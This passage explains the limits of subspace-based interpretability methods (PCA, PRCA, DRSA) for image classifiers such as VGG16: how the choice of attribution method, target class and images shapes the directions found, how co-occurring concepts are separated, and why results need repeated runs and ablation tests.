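PCA needs only activations, but PRCA and DRSA also need an attribution method, and different methods can give the same direction different relevance scores. For example, the first principal component of the TorchVision VGG16 is the same direction whichever method is used to score it. Its average relevance under LRP was 1.81 out of 11.47 for the whole layer, which suggests that it hardly matters. Under Shapley values, it was 21.81, more than the 17.22 for the whole layer, which suggests that it outweighs everything else.

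Chormai and colleagues chose LRP and Shapley values because their heatmaps did best in the patch-erasing test, where lower scores are better. On the same VGG16, LRP scored 5.78 and Shapley values 4.91, while gradient times input scored 7.08, not far below the 8.32 of a random heatmap. So the gradient may be a poor choice in practice, although it is the easiest context vector to compute and explain. LRP also has settings to choose, and for NFNet-F0 the researchers rejected the one with the best score because its heatmaps looked noisier.

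The subspaces DRSA finds depend on the chosen class, because the context vector describes the response of one class score. Running DRSA on "basketball" and on "zebra" divides the same layer in different ways, and neither division is a general list of the layer's concepts. Analysing related classes together can reveal what they share. When Chormai and colleagues analysed six kinds of butterfly together, they found a subspace for white dots that was relevant to both monarchs and admirals.

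The choice of images matters as much as it does for PCA. If the carton pictures had contained no watermarks, DRSA could not have found a watermark subspace, even though the classifier would still have relied on watermarks in other images. Graziani and colleagues call this dependence on the input data a main limitation of their method. Their strongest directions may be fairly robust, though. They used one in ten ImageNet training images, and *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports similar patterns for zebras, police vans and bubbles with one in a hundred.

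Concepts that occur together in the images remain hard to separate. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that labelled examples of "beard" and "necktie" give similar directions in networks trained on photographs of celebrities, because both appear mostly in pictures of men. They added a penalty that made the directions almost perpendicular, and the directions still detected their concepts nearly as well as before. This result gives some support to DRSA's use of perpendicular subspaces, but DRSA has no labels for checking that each subspace matches a concept, as Erogullari and colleagues could do for their directions.

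Like PCA, PRCA is unstable when two eigenvalues are close. DRSA can give different results even on the same data, since each run starts from random axes. An analyst should therefore repeat both methods on a second set of images, and also rerun DRSA from new starting points, before naming the directions. High relevance can't replace the ablation tests, because both methods choose their directions to make relevance large.
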